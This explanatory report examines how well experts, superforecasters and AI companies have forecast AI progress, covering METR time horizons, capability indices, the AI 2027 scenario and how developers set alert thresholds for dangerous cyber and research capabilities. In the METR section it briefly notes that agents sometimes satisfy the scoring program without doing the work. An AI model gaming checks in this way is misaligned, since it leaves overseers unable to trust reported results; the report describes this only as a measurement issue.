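The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. Participants were forecasting only a year ahead and could see recent scores, and many knew that companies were working hard on these tests. Participants did worst on Cybench, where some ignored the trend in the scores and others thought that companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

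The FrontierMath result, however, makes the respondents look more accurate than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The median of the whole group came out right because the two errors partly cancelled. Epoch AI also settled the forecasting question with its own tests, which tend to give lower scores than the companies' tests. Its highest figure for o3 was 18.7%.

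The group's performance also does not show that its members were right about the longer term. Those who expected machines to outdo people at everything only after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could be chance. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record elsewhere, came fourteenth.

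The forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the questionnaire gave them an outdated baseline. Its $4.7 billion total relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct baseline would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, closing roughly 40% of the gap with actual revenue.

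The rest came from growth itself. Many participants wrote that they were continuing a trend of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8 times. Unlike a benchmark score, which depends mostly on what a model can do, revenue also depends on how many people decide to pay, and there were only a few years of figures to learn from. Participants were also overconfident about revenue. When they gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, it did so 58% of the time for revenue, compared with 77% for FrontierMath.

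The same people who underestimated how much customers would spend on AI overestimated how much the public would worry about it. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute had meanwhile begun surveying experts more carefully. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 people who began answering monthly surveys in June 2025. The group includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their reasons in writing, so snap answers are less of a problem than in a single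 large survey.

Participants also give a range for many quantities, so the institute can separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. Each accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts, none of which is visible in a single median.

The median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected 90% or more by then. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The panel was chosen carefully and its reasons were collected with care, but the forecast was still off by more than three years.

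There was also a problem with how the institute reported one of the panel's most prominent results. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panel members would then choose each as the best match. It first reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out online that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

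An expert might think there is a 51% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will agree on it, and a 49% chance of hardly any progress. The most likely share of votes for "rapid" is then 100%, while the average over both possibilities is 51%. The question did not make clear which figure experts should give. In December 2025, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panel members would choose the rapid scenario.

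Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best match" covered them, and agreed that the published summary should include it. These faults make the scenario results hard to use, but they do not affect the panel's forecasts of measured quantities such as the FrontierMath score.

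### Open problems

All of these contests and benchmarks use problems whose answers somebody already knows. Many forecasters expected a long delay before AI could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. The best-known examples are the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000, and people had solved one by 2025.

In Grace's surveys, the milestone was for AI to solve one problem from a list of long-standing open problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans". The researchers who answered in 2023 put it 27 years away, later than any of the other 38 tasks in the survey. In December 2024 the team invited 19,874 researchers to a new survey and analysed 1,580 replies. According to Todd, the median date in those replies for the same milestone was about 2054.

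That is hard to reconcile with the same survey's forecast that machines would do every task better than people by 2042. A machine could in principle be better than every mathematician and still fail on the famous problems, but it would be odd for it to fail on every problem in a long list for another twelve years, when people would presumably have solved some of them.

The expert panel considered a much easier version, in which AI either solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helps to solve one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter putting the chance above 81% and another quarter putting it below 30%.

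On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Grace's team published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026 too, so the survey's forecast of 2054 was out of date almost as soon as it was published.

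| Forecast | Date or probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem | 50% by about 2054 | not comparable |
| Expert panel, 2025: AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |
| The same by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| The same by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |

The panel's forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 has held up fairly well, since the panel thought the event more likely than not and it happened. The panel was wrong about the timing, which shows only in its forecasts for earlier dates. An organisation that had asked only for the 2040 figure would have received a reasonable forecast but no warning that the event was a year away.

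A dispute about credit could matter for the researchers' version of the question. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with AI on related equations, accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that he and a colleague had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had some human help. This makes no difference to the panel's question, which required only substantial assistance from AI. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so the assessment of the 2054 forecast does not depend on how this dispute ends.

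Solving a problem that someone has chosen is only part of mathematical research. The 2016 survey had a separate milestone for routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals, including choosing what to prove, and respondents forecast it for about 2059. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote in a joint letter reported in The Straits Times that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that the AI companies' race for famous results could damage the field. Their concern is about the purpose of mathematics, and it does not support the forecasts that AI would take decades to solve the problems.

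### Who came closest

In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with the results. Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic.

He himself predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, a level AI had passed a year earlier, and put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had assumed there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the change, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast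 "pure fantasy".

It would be risky for organisations to simply follow the boldest forecasters. Whatever happens, someone will have predicted it, and Todd examined a period of unusually fast progress. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on short-term questions did not share a particular view of long-term risks, so a year of accurate forecasts is limited evidence of who will be right over decades.

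Todd's account of his mistakes is more useful. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread what a low benchmark score means. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can allow for this by extrapolating the logarithm of the odds instead of the score:

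L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of problems solved. Going from 2% to 4% raises L by 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% raises it by 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% raises it by only 0.20. A steady rise in L produces an S-shaped curve in p, with scores rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off below 100%.

FrontierMath shows the value of this method and its main weakness, which is sensitivity to the starting point. The best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Continuing that rise in L for nine more months gives about 88% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But the same calculation gives only about 55% if it starts a few weeks later, from the 24% that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

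The panel also underestimated progress on a measure with a longer history, the length of software tasks that AI can finish. Most members expected AI to complete three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

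## Software work: extrapolating the length of task AI can finish

METR, the research group behind this measure, calls it the time horizon and usually gives it for a success rate of 50% or 80%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's graph of it the most famous chart in AI. At a 50% success rate, a two-hour horizon means that a system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread the two hours as how long the system can work without stopping, but it usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person does.

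### From timed people to a curve

METR starts with a fixed set of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that software can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

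An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, so reviewers check suspicious runs. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the agent's chance of success, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which p is one half. The logarithms make the step from one hour to two count the same as the step from eight to sixteen.

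The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at t = h / 4^(1/β). It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

A 50% success rate can also hide uneven performance on tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The horizon does not show which tasks belong to each group.

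The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

### One year, two doubling times

Extrapolating the line takes one formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of days since then, and D is the doubling time in days. D is hard to choose. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it estimated D at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

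On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 196 days, the long-run rate, it would reach 5.3 × 2^(365/196), or about 19 hours, a year later. At the most recent rate, doubling every 89 days, it would reach 5.3 × 2^(365/89), or about 92 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) |
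|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | February 2027 |

All three rates come from the same graph, but their forecasts are much further apart after two years. The slowest rate gives a task length of about 71 hours, and the fastest gives 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work.

The fastest rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post that interprets the new data as tenfold growth a year, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Companies could rapidly increase spending on it only while it was a small part of their computing budget.

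### What forecasters expected of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she added a little in case the recent speed-up was real. She put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40.

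In February METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This was consistent with a forecast of 24 hours for December. But the model had appeared only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. By March Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess was over 100 hours, close to the fastest line in the table.

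METR's tasks could not show whether either forecast was right. In May, METR estimated a task length of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The 89-day line fits both 2026 estimates well, giving about 9 hours in February and 15 in April. The 196-day line gives about 7 and 9 hours, which are within both intervals but near the bottom.

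The expert panel described earlier answered a similar question about the 80% horizon between 20 April and 11 May, when the best published figure was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview, a model from April, at 3.1 hours. With more than seven months of the year left, that was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

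All three groups had expected growth slightly below even the long-run trend. A horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would reach 3.7 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every 196 days, and 5.8 hours if it doubled every 131 days. The median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

### Too few long tasks

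METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. If those estimates are systematically too long or too short, the apparent speed-up in 2025 could be partly an error. Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It also changed the estimates of how long a task a model can finish, cutting the figure for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

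When a model solves nearly every task in the test set, METR cannot tell how much longer a task it could finish. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. David Rein of METR warned about the Opus 4.6 figure: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the people METR timed as well as the tasks, calling the group small, biased and drawn from METR's peers. METR (2026) concedes part of this in a January note on limitations. Top engineers would be faster than the contractors, and METR ignores failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so random timing errors barely affect the doubling time. Witkin's criticism is stronger against the statement "this model can do 12-hour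 tasks" than against the trend.

A model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, even if it gets no worse at short ones. METR fits the whole curve with two numbers, so improvement on long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. The panel had to forecast this figure, which the note calls "kind of an afterthought".

### Whether growth is exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's data. METR had dismissed sigmoids because its own fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed when their paper came out.

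Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They caution that this comparison is unfair, because METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Errors in the horizon itself depend almost entirely on the newest models, so a curve that follows the last few points closely will have the smaller error.

Later models are a better test of the single sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection. The best models around the inflection, in June 2025, had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes, so the curve should level off a little above three hours. The paper's data ended in November 2025, just before METR measured Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours. The single sigmoid had failed within weeks of the paper's publication in February 2026.

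Ge and colleagues also made a more durable argument, in which they model capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and later training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own sigmoid. If one levels off as the other takes off, their product can look exponential for years, but it then stops growing unless a third technology arrives. This model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November update still found exponential growth in some capabilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but five months is a short time to detect a slowdown.

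Another objection is that there is little independent evidence for any curve. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled public records for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Many forecasters tie progress to the computing power used in training, but only seven of the systems had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. METR had produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements. Costa chose the sample, so these figures do not describe the whole field, but dozens of points on a graph may still share one organisation's errors.

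Costa also compared seven models' horizons on METR's old and new tasks. When horizons doubled on the old set, they grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. The two sets therefore don't measure growth on quite the same scale, yet the 196-day trend combines early models' results on the old set with later models' results on the new one.

### Capability indices

One way past a saturated test is to combine many tests. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula much like METR's:

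s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − d)))

Here s is a model's expected score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and k measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI estimates these values together from a large table of scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still get comparable values of C if other models' scores link their benchmarks. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones extend the scale.

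Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version, which uses a different mix of tests, rose at 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Forecasters convert these points into hours. Among models that METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 14/5 = 2.8 times, growing about sevenfold, and at 16.4 points it would grow nearly tenfold. At the first rate, the horizon would double about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. This is weak confirmation, because the five-point rule itself comes from METR's measurements.

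The conversion becomes fragile beyond the models used to establish it, because a small change in the assumed rate changes the result a lot. For a model 20 points above the last reliable measurement, a rate of five points per doubling gives a horizon 16 times as long. A rate of four points gives a horizon 32 times as long, and a rate of six gives one about 10 times as long.

Extrapolating the index also assumes that it rises steadily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's data to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's own index had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR's best guess for the overall acceleration was also about a factor of 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about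 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that such acceleration would continue. In it, AI companies automate their own research, and each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. The forecast depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 6/0.10 = 60 months. If each takes 5% less, they need 120 months. METR points out in its note on limitations that changing this one number in the AI Futures Project's later model can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer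 anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

The scenario's early numbers were too high. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum reader noted that its curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes, and months after the forecast date Mythos Preview reached only about three hours. Another reader noted that the top score on the software test SWE-bench had to reach 85% by the end of August 2025 for the scenario to hold, but it was about 75% at that point.

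The AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts on a wider set of measures. In 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, in mid-2027 AI would become good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. The group's largest error was expecting public attention to AI to grow much more than it did. Respondents to the 2025 survey made the same mistake.

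The scenario's grade depends on which measure is used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi took METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic to mean that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. The AI Futures Project had earlier thought that research speed was one of the measures on which events were furthest behind. That earlier grade may still be right if the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range.

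### Hours in tests, minutes at work

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that all of these curves badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Using records that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI agents, he found that the horizon at 80% success was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

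Converting the companies' capability scores into METR horizons gives about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer than Naam's figures. If those conversions are right, an AI system has already passed the eight hours that the panel's median expert expected in 2030. If Naam's figures describe the same ability, the true horizon is under 20 minutes.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had an answer to errors of this kind. Even if its horizons were ten times too long, the trend would still lead to AI doing tasks of days or weeks within a decade. A constant error only delays the date:

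delay = D × log₂(error)

A 33-fold error is about five doublings, which means a delay of 22 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days, or 32 months if it doubles every 196. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is therefore more serious. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies. Google published figures for only one period, so this claim rests on OpenAI's figures alone.

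### What OpenAI measured

For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the first of its two reports on the subject, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. The company also estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and left out cases whose outcome was unclear. Over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

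The November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set, self-contained and clearly specified | Whatever researchers chose to delegate |
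| Length | Mostly timed on people new to the task, but estimated for most long tasks | Estimated |
| Success | Software checks the result | An AI classifier judges the outcome |
| Comparison over time | Same tasks for every model | Tasks change from month to month |

The last difference makes growth hard to interpret. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rate would fall despite better agents if researchers started handing over messier work, and would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned what they are good at.

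The published percentages still allow a rough check on Naam's claim about growth. If tasks in the two bands typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), fitting METR's kind of curve to the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is between METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days. This estimate is crude, because each curve rests on only two points and the March figure lies outside both bands. But it suggests that, at 50% success, AI's horizon on real work at OpenAI has been growing about as fast as its horizon on the tests, from a much lower level. The slow growth Naam describes seems to be specific to the 80% success threshold, perhaps because AI fails even short tasks for reasons that have little to do with their length.

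### Why the levels differ

Part of the gap comes from the people used for comparison. METR's contractors see a task for the first time, like a new employee, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. Naam cites an estimate that someone familiar with the work may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates are based on such a person, this could account for a factor of ten of the gap and leave a factor of three or four.

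METR's own studies explain some of the rest. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In its note, METR estimates that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. A 33-fold gap between test tasks and office work is well within the variation METR reports.

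OpenAI's records show the same unevenness within one research department. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. A single horizon for "AI research" averages over these differences.

At the other extreme, agents have completed some very large projects with exact specifications. Cotra lists a web browser, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and the conversion of a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. She estimated in March that agents had a horizon of over 100 hours on such work. OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of about two hours for stronger models seven months later, at the same 50% success rate. The clarity of the request seems to matter at least as much as the model.

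The two measures describe different things, so Naam is right that planners should not treat them as interchangeable. But he goes too far in calling the curves wrong, because METR has always limited its claim to tasks like those in its set. A software manager deciding what to delegate this month should give more weight to records like OpenAI's. METR's fixed tasks are better evidence of how quickly the models themselves are improving.

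METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are demanding, but choosing what to test is an ordinary part of a researcher's job.

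Neither measure covers work that must almost never fail. According to METR's note, some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each length range. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, every model would have a measured 99% horizon of zero.

### When a long task becomes a project

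The time horizon may stop being a useful measure before the curve reaches months or years. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is almost impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on the last. A month-long task can usually be split into parts, and a year-long project almost always can. METR already does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task.

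If every long project were only a chain of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to do projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software, because agents are cheap and can keep far more detailed records than people have the patience for.

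One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A month of work that four people could split evenly would count as about a week, but a month-long problem that couldn't be divided would still count as a month.

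## AI developers' forecasts of their own models and of dangerous capabilities

AI companies also forecast what their own models will be able to do, and some of these forecasts affect how they train and release the next model. If a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, the company needs safeguards before anyone can misuse it. It has to train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, and stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This work takes weeks or months, so a company that starts only when a test confirms the danger is already late. When OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework, its policy for such risks, it promised to forecast the risks as well as track them.

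A developer can warn of a dangerous capability only weeks before confirming it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model still in development. It based this on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. By 1 September, 25 days later, it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

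OpenAI's safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. In mid-August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and much of the work involving Astra had stopped until engineers could move it to more secure systems. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Astra caused only part of the delay, because an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had also prompted some of these changes. But with a few months' notice, OpenAI could probably have done much of this work without pausing training.

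### How Google DeepMind sets an alarm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is designed to give more warning of dangerous capabilities. It defines Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to create a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it is to each level. They try to give the model suitable tools and computing power, because people outside the company may later do the same.

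The company also sets alert thresholds, which should go off when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, and choosing its size requires a forecast of how fast models will improve. In the simplest case,

A = C − r × T

Here A is the alert threshold, C is the critical level, r is the rate of improvement and T is the warning time needed. Suppose the critical level is 80 points on some test, scores rise by three points a month, and the company needs six months' warning. The alert threshold should then be 80 − 3 × 6 = 62. If progress speeds up to six points a month, the same threshold gives only three months' warning. Google DeepMind tests more often or moves the threshold when progress makes the gap between the threshold and the critical level too small.

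An alert does not block a release. Staff assess how close the model is to the critical level, consulting outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan, usually to apply safeguards. If they judge that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, they may move the threshold instead.

Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company can release it only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company may take rival models into account, since releasing its own adds little risk if others are equally capable and poorly protected. If a model reaches a critical level in AI research, the company must also make this judgement before any high-risk internal use.

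This leaves Google DeepMind a lot of discretion. Moving a threshold makes sense if the test was too easy, but a company in a hurry could also move it to avoid a delay. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

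### What a company can predict before training

It would be better still to know a model's abilities before paying to train it. In 2023 OpenAI, in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, described two successful predictions of this kind. One was of the model's final loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models, none using more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve to their losses:

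L(C) = aC^b + c

A curve relating a model's loss to the computing power used in training predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately. On this curve, loss falls as computing power increases, but some loss would remain however large the model became.

Few people outside an AI company care about loss, so OpenAI also predicted scores on part of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. This time the small models were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) would fall steadily as computing power grew. For example, if a thousandfold increase halves −ln(pass rate) for a problem, the pass rate rises from 10% to 32%, because halving a number's logarithm gives the logarithm of its square root.

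OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Leaving out the hardest problems matters for safety because a dangerous ability is likely to be one that small models lack entirely, and forecasters can't fit a curve when every small model scores zero.

Other tasks did not follow the trend. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can recognise that a bet was sensible even though it lost. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, so extrapolation would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but it answered almost everything correctly.

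*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%, as the models' loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern. Experimental details also mattered. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices, among other differences. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they think better methods may make predictions more reliable.

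*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns 30% to the right answer and 35%, 20% and 15% to the three wrong ones. It picks the 35% answer and scores nothing. If a larger model assigns 34% to the right answer and no more than 33% to any wrong one, it gets full marks. But if it assigns 40% to a wrong answer, it still fails, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did. Forecasters therefore also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

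*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss, meaning that they predict text equally well, tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have known those abilities in advance. A company can therefore learn a good deal about a planned model from an existing model with the same loss. This is little help to the company building the most advanced model, because it has no such model to compare it with.

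*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on data from many public models to predict how scores change during training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The method needs a record of the model's earlier scores on a task, so it is better suited to predicting the rest of a training run than to predicting an ability that has not yet appeared.

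All of these methods also start from a model's initial training on text, so they do not cover the later training, on problems whose answers can be checked, that produced much of the progress since 2024.

### Forecasting OpenAI's risk levels

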